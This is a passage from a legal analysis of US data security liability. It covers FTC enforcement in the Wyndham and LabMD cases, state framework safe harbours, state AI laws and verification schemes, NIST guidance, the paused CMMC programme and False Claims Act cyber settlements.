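2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Applied to data security, this test closely resembles Learned Hand's comparison of the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. The Third Circuit called the test a cost-benefit analysis that considers the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security, and what stronger security would cost consumers.

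### Wyndham and fair notice

Most companies settled, so no appeals court ruled on the FTC's power over data security until the hotel company Wyndham challenged the agency in court. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, taking card data from more than 619,000 consumers and causing at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text, that one hotel's system used "micros" as both user name and password, and that another hotel connected to the company network with an operating system that had not had a security update in more than three years. Wyndham did not watch for the malware used in the first attack, and the hackers used it again.

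Wyndham argued that a business does not treat customers unfairly when criminals attack the business itself. The court rejected this because a company can be liable for a foreseeable crime that its own conduct made easier. Pennsylvania's highest court later reasoned in much the same way in the UPMC case. Wyndham also warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets for failing to sweep up banana peels. The court replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if it left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell.

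The harder issue was fair notice. The Constitution bars the government from punishing people under a law that does not give fair notice of what it prohibits, and the FTC had issued no rule stating what security it expected of a company like Wyndham. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported Wyndham, argued that without such a rule no business could know in advance what the agency would call unfair.

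Wyndham wanted the court to ask whether the company could have known the FTC's requirements with "ascertainable certainty". Courts use that strict test when they defer to an agency's interpretation of the law, because the agency may choose a reading that companies could not have predicted. But Wyndham had also insisted, seven times by the court's count, that the FTC had no interpretation deserving deference. The court held Wyndham to this position. With nothing to defer to, judges had to interpret the statute themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. Under a civil law regulating business, a company has such notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. The Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024, so this less strict test may now apply more widely.

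Wyndham clearly had that much notice. The FTC accused it of having no firewall at critical points and no encryption for some customer files, rather than weak firewalls or weak encryption. The court thought the risk of liability should have been "painfully clear" after the second attack.

Two kinds of FTC publication strengthened this conclusion. A 2007 guidebook for businesses recommended encryption, firewalls, strong passwords and prompt software updates, much the same measures that Wyndham allegedly lacked, though it did not claim that the law required any of its recommendations. The FTC had also published its complaints from four or five earlier unfairness cases. The court compared Wyndham's alleged failings with those in the 2006 complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor, and found a close match for every item. CardSystems, too, had allegedly omitted "simple, low-cost and readily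 available defenses".

The consent orders mattered little, because they contained no admission of liability and mostly set out what a company had to do in future. The judges also doubted whether businesses in 2008 knew to read FTC complaints. When asked, the agency's lawyer said only that a careful general counsel would pay attention to what the FTC was doing.

The FTC did not need a formal rule because, as Wyndham accepted, an agency may develop the law through individual cases. The Washington Legal Foundation's objection is therefore strongest in borderline cases. The court acknowledged that some would arise, but held that fair notice does not require a law precise enough to eliminate them all.

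The ruling came before trial, so the court never decided whether Wyndham's security was unfair. Wyndham settled in December 2015. The consent order required annual audits of its card data security under PCI DSS, a private industry standard. If Wyndham obtained the necessary certifications, it would be treated as meeting the order's general security requirement.

### LabMD and orders to be reasonable

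Three years later the FTC lost a case over the wording it had used since Guess. At LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, a billing manager's computer ran LimeWire, a music-sharing program, against company policy. The program exposed a file with the personal information of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that others were searching for it. LabMD refused, and Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

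The FTC's complaint went well beyond LimeWire. The agency listed seven general failings, including poor staff training and a lack of vulnerability testing, which it said "taken together" amounted to unreasonable security. An administrative law judge within the agency dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not proved that substantial injury had happened or was likely. The commissioners reversed that decision in 2016 and ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme, even though the laboratory had stopped operating.

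The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama, threw out the order. Judge Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce it. In his example, the agency says LabMD's programme lacks some measure, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and an equally qualified FTC expert disagrees. The judge cannot determine from the order which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC could come back to ask for y and then z, and the court would end up managing LabMD's business.

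Juries in negligence cases routinely choose between rival experts. This case differed because of the penalty, which by then was up to $41,484 for each violation or each day of a continuing one. Due process requires an order backed by such penalties to be specific. Tjoflat suggested that an order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs would have been easy to enforce.

The ruling limited the FTC's remedy more than its standard of liability. Tjoflat assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's failure to maintain reasonable security was unfair, so the decision did not openly conflict with *Wyndham*, as TeachPrivacy noted. But he also wrote that unfairness must rest on the Constitution, a statute or the common law, and said the FTC's source was the common law of negligence. If other courts adopt this view, the FTC could be affected by the dispute between Pennsylvania and Georgia over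 whether a duty to protect data exists. Tjoflat relied on a general definition of negligence, though, and did not examine any state's law.

Boshell wrote in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* that the decision called existing FTC orders into question, since many had similar terms. The court's demand for precision led the agency to make its orders more specific in 2019. Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, explained in January 2020 that new orders still required a general security programme but added specific safeguards to address the failings in each complaint, such as yearly staff training, access controls, monitoring for security incidents, software updates and encryption. Outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, and a senior executive had to certify compliance every year.

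### Whether the settlements form a common law

Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that the FTC's settlements work much like common law. The agency decides similar cases in similar ways, publishes its complaints, and adds to its demands gradually, while lawyers study the results to advise clients who were not involved. A year later, the court in *Wyndham* gave this view some support by treating earlier complaints as evidence of notice. The FTC encourages companies to read its cases this way. Its guide *Start with security* (2023) draws ten lessons from more than 80 enforcement actions. In the original 2015 version, the lessons included testing for the vulnerabilities OWASP identifies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Releases Start with Security Guide to Practical Lessons*.

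A settlement is not a precedent. The same guide says that no court made any findings in these cases and that the specific terms of each order apply only to the company that signed it. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and a company may settle a weak case because fighting it would cost more. The complaints also tend to list several failings as unreasonable "taken together", so a reader cannot tell which would have been enough alone.

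Under the FTC Act, if the FTC wins a contested case and issues a final order, it can seek penalties from any other company that knowingly engages in the same practice, though that company may still dispute that the practice is unfair. Congress excluded consent orders, which the FTC uses to settle cases, from this provision.

The objection is right about the settlements' legal force, but they can still serve as evidence against other companies, much as a private safety standard does in a negligence case. A court remains free to reject that evidence. It is strongest for flaws like SQL injection, which had a published description and a cheap, reliable fix before the FTC sued anyone. Prompt injection exploits a similar confusion between data and instructions, but nobody has found an equally dependable fix for it. A company whose AI agent is compromised by such an attack could fairly argue that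 the SQL injection cases do not establish what it should have done. Those cases would still count against the company if it had ignored cheap precautions, such as limiting what the agent could access.

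## State laws that make a framework a minimum or a defence

Many state legislatures, like the FTC, require reasonable security without listing specific measures, but a few states have tied that standard to named frameworks. California's Attorney General declared the Critical Security Controls, published by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a minimum. Under that standard, a business that omits any control that applies to it has failed to provide reasonable security. Ohio's legislature instead made following a framework a defence, with no penalty for ignoring it. The CIS controls are one of several frameworks a business can choose there.

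### California's twenty controls

In February 2016 Kamala Harris, then Attorney General, released the California Department of Justice's *California Data Breach Report* (2016). It analysed 657 breaches reported over four years, which exposed more than 49 million records of Californians. State law already required businesses that held such records to use "reasonable security procedures and practices". The report interpreted that requirement using the 20 CIS Controls, which it called a minimum for every organisation that collects or keeps personal information. It stated that failing to implement all the controls that apply to an organisation's environment "constitutes a lack of reasonable security".

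Federal agencies drew up the controls in 2008, and government and private experts have developed them since. The Center, a non-profit, now manages the list, which was formerly called the SANS Top 20. The controls are listed in order of priority. An inventory of devices comes first because an organisation cannot protect devices it does not know it has. Each control contains more detailed actions, and an organisation picks those that suit its size and data. For example, a small firm might count its computers by hand, while a large one would use software to detect them.

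The Department matched the controls to the breaches in its files. Keeping an inventory of devices and encrypting portable ones, for example, could have protected more than 2.7 million people whose data was on lost or stolen equipment. This is good evidence that the controls address common causes of breaches, but it does not show that omitting one is always careless, since a control may cost a particular business more than it saves.

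The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General*, called the report a "striking effort to regulate-by-report" and its rule on omissions a bright line. The rule is less clear than that, because someone must first decide which controls apply and, as Hanson Bridgett (2016) pointed out, each business may choose a proportionate way to meet them. A business that omits an applicable control falls short, but one that implements all 20 only meets what the Department called "a floor". The Department also recommended further measures, such as offering customers multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

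The report did not change the law. Its opening pages say it is not legal advice or "policy of the State of California". Hanson Bridgett inferred that the Attorney General would nonetheless use the controls as enforcement guidelines where no statute, case or regulation settled the matter. The controls may therefore indicate whom the state will sue, but a court decides for itself what "reasonable" means. In a negligence case, the report would probably be evidence for the jury, like other recommendations from government agencies. It could also help show that a California business had fair notice, as the FTC's guidebook did in Wyndham's case, so the business would now struggle to argue that nobody had warned it about missing basic controls.

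Since 2020, the California Consumer Privacy Act has let consumers claim damages without proving a loss if thieves take their unencrypted personal data because a business failed to maintain reasonable security. Each affected consumer can claim a sum within a fixed range, originally $100 to $750, so a breach affecting 100,000 people could cost a business at least $10 million. The act does not define reasonable security or name a framework, so plaintiffs can cite the 2016 report, but defendants can dispute it. California's newer rules on cybersecurity audits, in force since January 2026, mention a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, but only as an example. A business may reuse an audit based on that framework if the audit also meets the rules' requirements.

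The minimum of 20 controls in the Attorney General's report is also out of date, because the Center reorganised its list into 18 in 2021.

### Ohio's defence, step by step

Nevada and Washington had already protected businesses that followed the payment card standard. In 2018 Ohio extended this kind of protection to personal information in general and let businesses choose among frameworks. The statute, the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, creates an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove, as Wendel explained in *Bill Analysis*, the legislature's official summary. A business sued over a data breach must show that:

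1. it created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme with administrative, technical and physical safeguards;
2. it designed the programme to keep the information secure and confidential, to protect against "any anticipated threats or hazards", and to prevent access likely to lead to identity theft or fraud;
3. it based the programme's scale on its size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of the information, and the cost and availability of security tools; and
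4. the programme "reasonably conforms" to a framework on the statute's list.

The factors in the third condition resemble Hand's weighing of cost against risk, but they also include the business's resources, so Ohio allows a poorer business to do less. Hand's formula has no term for the defendant's resources, so a poor barge owner needed an attendant aboard as much as a rich one did.

Ohio's list includes the CIS Controls, the ISO 27000 family of international standards, the federal government's scheme for assessing cloud services, and three NIST entries, among them its general Cybersecurity Framework. A business subject to federal security rules for health care or finance may rely on those rules instead, if its programme reasonably conforms to all of them. The payment card standard counts only together with another framework on the list, so Target's certificate would not have been enough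 on its own.

The statute does not specify how closely a programme must follow a framework before it "reasonably conforms". The committee version that Wendel summarised required a programme that "reasonably complies", and the legislature kept that verb in the final act only for the payment card standard. "Conforms" suggests something looser, perhaps a programme that follows a framework's structure without satisfying every item. A looser standard helps a business whose security had a small defect on the day of the breach, since such a defect could defeat Nevada's shield. But it also makes the defence harder to prove. The law firm Vorys, in *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, noted that many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. ZwillGen, another law firm, expected similar difficulty in proving conformity with the federal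 rules because their requirements are flexible. A trial could therefore depend on two experts who disagree about conformity, like those Judge Tjoflat imagined disagreeing about LabMD's security programme.

When a framework changes, a business has one year from the publication of the final revision to comply with it. Ohio, like Nevada, therefore lets outside bodies change the effect of its law without a vote. However, an Ohio business that falls behind only loses a defence, whereas a Nevada merchant breaks the law.

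In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may accept that a company followed its industry's standard and still find that it should have done more, as Hand did with the tugs that lacked radios. In Ohio, a successful defence ends the claim, so a jury cannot make that finding. But the words "any anticipated threats" in the second condition may leave some room for the same argument. Suppose a company's programme conforms to NIST's framework but has no safeguards against prompt injection, although its own engineers had warned of the attack. A plaintiff could argue that the company designed its programme without regard to a threat it anticipated, and so never qualified for the defence. If courts read the condition this way, following a framework would not excuse a company for ignoring a danger it knew about. A court that gave weight mainly to the framework would allow the defence.

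The defence covers only tort claims alleging that poor security led to a data breach. It would not have helped Target against Mastercard's charge, which Target owed under contract. A "data breach" occurs only when someone accesses and acquires computerised data without authority, creating a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. The definition would probably cover an attacker who used prompt injection to make an AI agent hand over customer records. It would not cover an agent that paid the wrong supplier or deleted a client's files, so the company would have to defend its conduct under ordinary negligence law.

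Some lawyers feared that the act would turn the frameworks into a standard of care and give plaintiffs what ZwillGen called a "roadmap". To prevent this, the Ohio General Assembly wrote in *Substitute Senate Bill Number 220* that the act does not "create a minimum cybersecurity standard that must be achieved" and must not be read to impose liability on businesses that do not comply. The act also gives nobody a right to sue over a failure to follow it. These clauses should stop a plaintiff from arguing that a business without a qualifying programme broke a statute and was therefore negligent per se. But the plaintiff does not need the act to argue that the same NIST framework is evidence of what careful businesses do, so the clauses do not keep the framework from the jury.

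### Utah, Connecticut and Texas

Three other states adapted Ohio's design, and two of them offered businesses much less.

| State and year | Who can use it | What the business gains | What it has to follow | How it can lose the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Businesses that handle personal information | A complete defence to tort claims over a data breach | Reasonable conformity to a listed framework | It cannot prove one of the conditions |
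| Utah, 2021 | Individuals and businesses | Defences to claims over weak security, a poor response to a breach, or a failure to notify victims | Reasonable conformity to a recognised framework | It knew of the threat and did not act in reasonable time |
| Connecticut, 2021 | Businesses that handle personal information | No punitive damages in tort | One of six frameworks, plus the card standard for card data, or federal rules | Gross negligence, or wilful or wanton conduct |
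| Texas, 2025 | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees | No exemplary (punitive) damages | Requirements that increase with the number of employees | It cannot show a compliant programme at the time of the breach |

Utah enacted its law on 11 March 2021, according to Hinshaw's *Utah Becomes the Second U.S. State to Establish Affirmative Defenses* (2021). The law firm Wiley's newsletter, *Utah Establishes a Legal Safe Harbor for Companies* (2021), describes three separate defences, two of which cover what a company does after a breach. According to Byte Back's *Utah Gets a New Data Breach Defense Law* (2021), a programme reasonably conforms to a framework only if the business designed it to protect the type of information that was taken and it is "a reasonable security program". A Utah defendant therefore has to prove something close to reasonable care, as well as showing that its programme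 matches a framework on paper.

Utah's statute also denies the defence to a business that had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedies within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result (Utah Legislature, 2021). Target, which was slow to act on its software's alerts, would probably have lost it. A risk assessment does not count as notice. Otherwise, a business that looked for weaknesses would be in a worse legal position than one that never checked. The exception is clearer than Ohio's reference to anticipated threats, but it applies only if a remedy is known, so it would do little for the victims of attacks that nobody can reliably prevent, such as many forms of prompt injection.

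Connecticut's law, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 747*, bars only punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, and still allows ordinary claims for compensation. The Connecticut Governor's Office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Strengthening Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* (2021) emphasised that other legal rights would survive. JD Supra's *Hold the punitive damages* (2021) notes an exception where the lack of reasonable controls resulted from gross negligence or from wilful or wanton conduct. Courts seldom award punitive damages for anything less, so businesses may gain very little from the law.

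The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) offers the same kind of benefit, but only to smaller businesses. A firm with fewer than 20 employees must meet "simplified requirements", such as password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 employees must meet moderate requirements, including the first tier of the CIS Controls, and one with 100 to 249 must comply with the statute's framework requirements in full. However, a separate clause requires every programme to conform to a recognised framework, whatever the firm's size. Taken literally, both clauses would apply to a ten-person firm, which would make the simplified requirements pointless. A court would probably try to avoid that reading, but a small firm deciding how much security to buy cannot be sure.

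### The case for and against safe harbours

Supporters say that safe harbours make clear what businesses should do and reward them for doing it. Wyndham complained that the FTC had never stated what security it expected, and Ohio's list partly answers that complaint. Senator Bob Hackett, who sponsored the Ohio act, said in the Ohio Senate's *Hackett Bill Aimed at Incentivizing Increased Cybersecurity for Businesses Signed by Governor* that it would lead businesses to "invest more resources the right way". The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *Ohio Chamber Supports Business Cybersecurity Safe Harbor* stressed that the scheme was voluntary, and that a business without a programme would simply be unable to raise the defence. A safe harbour can also protect a careful company from a jury that too readily infers carelessness from a breach.

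A safe harbour benefits a company only to the extent that it removes liability. In Georgia, a company may defeat a negligence claim without a safe harbour, so it would have less reason to qualify for one. The incentive is stronger in states such as Pennsylvania, where courts recognise a duty to protect data.

One objection is that businesses will produce documents instead of security. All four states require a business to maintain its programme, and Ohio also requires the business to comply with it, so documents alone should not qualify. But a court checks this only in a lawsuit after a breach, often using records the business wrote itself.

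Victims may also go uncompensated. Negligence law already leaves them unpaid when the company took reasonable care, so a complete defence makes a difference mainly when a company followed the framework but was still careless. This happens if the framework omits a precaution worth taking. In the earlier example of the company whose AI agent pays clients' bills, human approval of payments to new accounts would cost $200,000 a year and save the clients $400,000 in expected losses. Ordinary negligence law gives the company a reason to pay for the approval step. If a state offered a defence like Ohio's to companies that follow a framework for AI agents, and the framework did not mention human approval, the company could save the $200,000 and leave its clients with the extra $400,000 in expected losses. If the framework did include the approval step, the defence would give the company a further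 reason to adopt it.

A complete defence thus gives companies more reason to do what the framework lists and less reason to do anything beyond it. Contracts, reputation and regulators may still push them further, and evidence is needed to show how people respond in practice. Connecticut and Texas avoid most of this problem because companies there must still compensate the people they carelessly harm, although this makes the reward for following a framework much smaller. Their approach looks safer for a new technology whose main dangers are still coming to light, because a legislature that grants complete immunity is relying on the framework to cover everything important.

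### Framework defences in state AI laws

Colorado included the idea in its 2024 AI Act but abandoned it before it took effect. The Act required companies that developed or deployed "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. These were systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing or health care. A company that found and corrected a violation itself would have had a defence if it otherwise complied with NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework or a comparable framework.

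Governor Jared Polis, who had signed Colorado's 2024 AI act with reservations, signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that the 2024 act will never take effect and that the legislature dropped the duty of care. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law does not require risk-management programmes or impact assessments either. It relies on transparency, record-keeping and consumer rights. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower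 Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the law replacing Colorado's AI Act removes many important safety and testing requirements. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will still use AI governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. If so, a framework in Colorado will be evidence, as it is under the common law, but not the basis of a statutory defence.

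The new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about consumers. An AI agent that screens job applicants could be covered, but one that pays invoices or writes software would not be, even if it caused serious damage.

Texas kept a defence of this kind in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. A company sued by the state's attorney general can escape liability if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. A company that discovered the violation through testing does not need to follow a framework. The act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents, but its main prohibitions concern intentional misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate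 unlawfully. The act therefore has little bearing on agents that cause harm by mistake.

Virginia's legislature passed a bill with a stronger rule in 2025. Following NIST's AI framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, would have been enough to meet the bill's requirements, according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Legislature Passes First AI Bill of 2025* (2025). Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill that March, according to the legal tracker Ungovr.

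Connecticut passed an AI act in 2026 that requires courts to presume a company was careful enough if it met the act's own requirements (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The presumption covers companies that build, integrate or deploy AI, and the other side may rebut it. Following a voluntary framework does not earn the presumption. A company may also have a defence if it discovers a violation by red-teaming (attacking its own system to find faults) and cures it within 60 days. The legislature has in effect written its own list of requirements, so an outside body cannot change them by publishing a new version of its framework.

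### Independent verification in Virginia and Connecticut

In 2026 both states also considered rewarding companies that pass an outside assessment. An independent verification organisation, approved by the state, would check whether an AI system meets standards for preventing harm. Because this check would take place before an accident, it might avoid the dispute between experts that a defence like Ohio's makes likely. However, payment card assessors also worked in advance, and at least seven companies they had cleared later lost card data.

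An early version of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) was meant to make verifiers more accountable than the card assessors were. A state agency would have licensed them. To obtain a licence, an applicant had to define an acceptable level for each risk it proposed to verify, choose measurable targets, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The agency had to revoke the licence if a verified system caused material harm of the type the verifier was supposed to prevent, or if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete, although it could first let the verifier correct the problem. The bill covered applications as well as the models inside them, so it would have covered agents. But verification was voluntary and gave a company no protection in court, so it is unclear why many companies would have sought it.

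Virginia's legislature replaced the scheme with a study. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the bill in April after votes of 84–14 and 40–0, according to Fathom (2026), a group that advocates independent verification. *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) directs a state commission to assess whether such a system is feasible and report by 1 November 2026. The act creates no duties for AI companies and no defence.

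Connecticut went further, with a pilot programme that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own targets, and explains where appropriate how its methods align with guidance from bodies such as NIST. The department then decides whether to approve the applicant. This gives verifiers a larger role than the one described by Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. In a statement published by Fathom, she said that the government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts check them.

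A verified company gains little. It may present its verification in court only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model, and only if the verification covered the specific harm or risk at issue. The verification is not admissible in an enforcement action by the state. Where it is admissible, it counts as evidence but creates no presumption in the company's favour. Courts generally admit evidence that a company followed industry standards anyway, so the act's restrictions may offset almost all of its benefit. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) adds that a company cannot use its verification if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

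The limits matter especially for AI agents. Verifiers may assess the risk of "data privacy harms", but a company sued over a privacy breach or a mistaken payment could not rely on the result if nobody was injured and no property was damaged. The act also refers throughout to AI models and never mentions agents. A model that passes an assessment may become unsafe when a company connects it to a bank account and lets it act without approval. The act tells verifiers to reassess a model after a material change to its "deployment context or intended use", which should include such a connection. But that duty falls on the model's verifier, and someone else may have connected the model to the account.

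## NIST guidance in federal contracts

Two of the NIST documents on Ohio's list have become mandatory for some organizations, in different ways. The Cybersecurity Framework is general advice that a president later made binding on federal agencies. Special Publication 800-171 (SP 800-171) lists 110 security requirements that the US military writes into its suppliers' contracts.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

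In February 2013, after cybersecurity legislation had stalled in Congress, President Obama ordered NIST to assemble standards for reducing cyber risk to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. NIST published the first version of its voluntary framework a year later. It grouped the results that good security should achieve under five headings (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and referred readers to other standards for the methods. An organisation uses the framework to describe its current and target levels of security, then works to close the gap. NIST wrote in the preliminary version that the framework complements an organisation's existing risk management and does not replace it.

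In May 2017 President Trump ordered the head of every federal agency to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to manage cyber risk. A president can require this of executive branch agencies but needs authority from Congress to require it of private companies.

Many lawyers expected courts to extend the framework to companies anyway. While NIST was still drafting it, *Who's Afraid of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework?*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reported that the standards were widely expected to drive negligence liability after a breach, since courts welcome a definition that the government has endorsed. In *Toward a Global Cybersecurity Standard of Care* (2015), Scott Shackelford and co-authors argued that court decisions on cyber attacks had been haphazard, partly because nobody had settled what good practice was. They wrote that the framework had "the potential to shape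 standards" for the whole private sector, and perhaps in countries such as Britain and India that also preferred a voluntary approach. A year later, *The Global Uptake of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (Wolff, Lerner and colleagues, 2016) already described it as a baseline standard of care, particularly for organisations under US regulators.

So far legislatures have done more than courts to fulfil the prediction. Ohio and the states that copied its design refer to the framework in their statutes. Courts had little need to consider it in the leading data security cases. Pennsylvania's highest court decided only that UPMC owed a duty, and Georgia's rejected the claim, so neither had to say which measures reasonable care required. The attacks on Wyndham happened years before the framework existed. Plaintiffs in data breach cases now often cite it as an industry standard, but most of these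 cases settle or end on a preliminary motion, and juries rarely decide whether a company that ignored the framework was careless. No appeals court appears to have held that the framework sets the standard of care, though courts have had a decade to do so. This record does not refute Shackelford and co-authors, who wrote only of the framework's potential.

The framework's flexibility may be part of the reason. FTC staff wrote in a 2016 blog post that there was no such thing as complying with it, because it was not a standard or a checklist. A lawyer quoted in The Cybersecurity Law Report concluded that the FTC would still look at the facts of each case, including how vigorously a company followed its own programme. Because the framework lets each organisation choose its own target, it is harder for a plaintiff to show that a company departed from it than to show that the company had no firewall.

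### How SP 800-171 became a contract term

SP 800-171 is much closer to a checklist. NIST published it in 2015 for businesses and universities that hold controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is not secret but may not be made public by the holder. Engineering drawings for a military part are a typical example. The requirements include training staff, limiting who can reach the information and using multi-factor authentication.

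NIST cannot impose these requirements on private companies, but the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, did so through its contracts. A standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors that handle this information to implement SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents. Contractors must include the clause in their contracts with subcontractors that receive the information. The obligation dates from 2017, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

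The clause originally referred to whichever revision of SP 800-171 was current when the department invited bids. But in May 2024, shortly before NIST issued Revision 3, the department fixed the requirement at Revision 2. A customer can decide quickly whether to accept an outside body's changes. Nevada's law also refers to the current version of the payment card standard, but the legislature would have to amend the statute to reject a new version.

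For years the Defense Department mostly took contractors' word that they complied. Since late 2020 it has required many of them to post a score in a government database. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on the requirement's importance, so scores can fall as low as −203. The score lets the department compare contractors, but each contractor calculates its own. According to CSIS, the department's inspector general examined ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation of the NIST standards. The sample was small, but the result suggests that self-reporting was not working.

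### The certification programme and its suspension

In response, the department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 and finalised a simpler version in 2024. Level 1 covers 15 basic requirements for contractors with less sensitive information, Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and Level 3 adds further measures for high-priority programmes. For most contractors at Level 2, the main change would have been an outside check of security they had already promised. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) gives the department's estimate that 35% of defence contractors would need an outside assessment at Level 2, while only 2% could assess themselves at that level.

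The department planned to phase the programme in over three years, but suspended most of it on 13 July 2026.

| Planned start | Requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Self-assessment at Level 1 or Level 2 | In force |
| November 2026 | Outside certification for many Level 2 contractors | Suspended |
| November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Suspended |
| November 2028 | CMMC requirements in all covered contracts | Suspended |

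Officials cited cost and a shortage of assessors as the main reasons for the suspension. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* reports that they compared the limited supply of assessors with the more than 100,000 contractors that would eventually need assessment. In late 2025 the country had 92 approved assessment organisations. If every contractor needed an assessment every three years, each organisation would have had to complete about one a day, including weekends, unless more organisations entered the market.

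The argument about cost is weaker. According to CSIS, the department estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration put the total at up to $594,000, but that figure includes remediation, such as new systems, encryption and staff. Contractors that handled controlled information had owed the government that security since 2017, so much of the cost of certification was probably the cost of meeting an existing obligation. But some large contractors had begun to demand Level 2 from small subcontractors that handled no controlled information, and for those firms the expense was new.

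The suspension did not change contractors' underlying duty. According to the Department of War, they must still meet the 110 requirements, assess themselves every three years and affirm their compliance every year. The department also carries out some assessments itself. Contracting officers were instructed to remove the outside certification requirement from existing contracts.

A task force had 60 days to review the programme. In September Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that industry had sent more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). Davies also wanted the programme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. The payment card industry had the same difficulty when Target lost card data eight weeks after passing an assessment.

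Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of the reporting, lists clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other frameworks, a move to Revision 3 and possibly a narrower restart of outside certification. The department had approved none of these options. As of early December 2026, the programme remains paused in its first phase, with no announced restart date.

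### Liability for a false score

With outside certification suspended, the main legal pressure on a contractor to score itself honestly comes from the False Claims Act, an 1863 federal law against defrauding the government. A contractor is liable if it knowingly makes a false statement that is material to the government's decision to pay. "Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, but not an honest mistake. The contractor may owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

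A contractor's liability comes from making a false statement about its security, so the government does not have to show that an attacker got in or that anyone suffered harm. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* (2026) concludes from recent settlements that "liability attaches to the false certification itself". The FTC's early cases were similar. For example, the FTC acted against Guess for promising encryption that the company did not provide. A contractor that truthfully reports a score of 40 has not made a false claim, although it may lose the contract.

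The False Claims Act also gives employees a financial reason to report violations, because they can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, usually between 15% and 30%. An engineer who knows that a contractor's reported security score is wrong can sue before a breach happens, whereas in an ordinary negligence case, outsiders tend to learn about weak security only after one.

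The Justice Department began its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, which applies the act to cybersecurity, in October 2021. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Settles Another Cyber FCA Suit* (2025) counted ten settlements under it by May 2025. Four cases show the range of allegations:

| Contractor and year | Settlement | What the government or a whistleblower alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | $9 million | The company misrepresented its compliance with security clauses in defence and NASA contracts |
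| MORSECORP, 2025 | $4.6 million | It reported a score of 104, learned from a consultant that the true figure was −142, and took almost a year to correct it |
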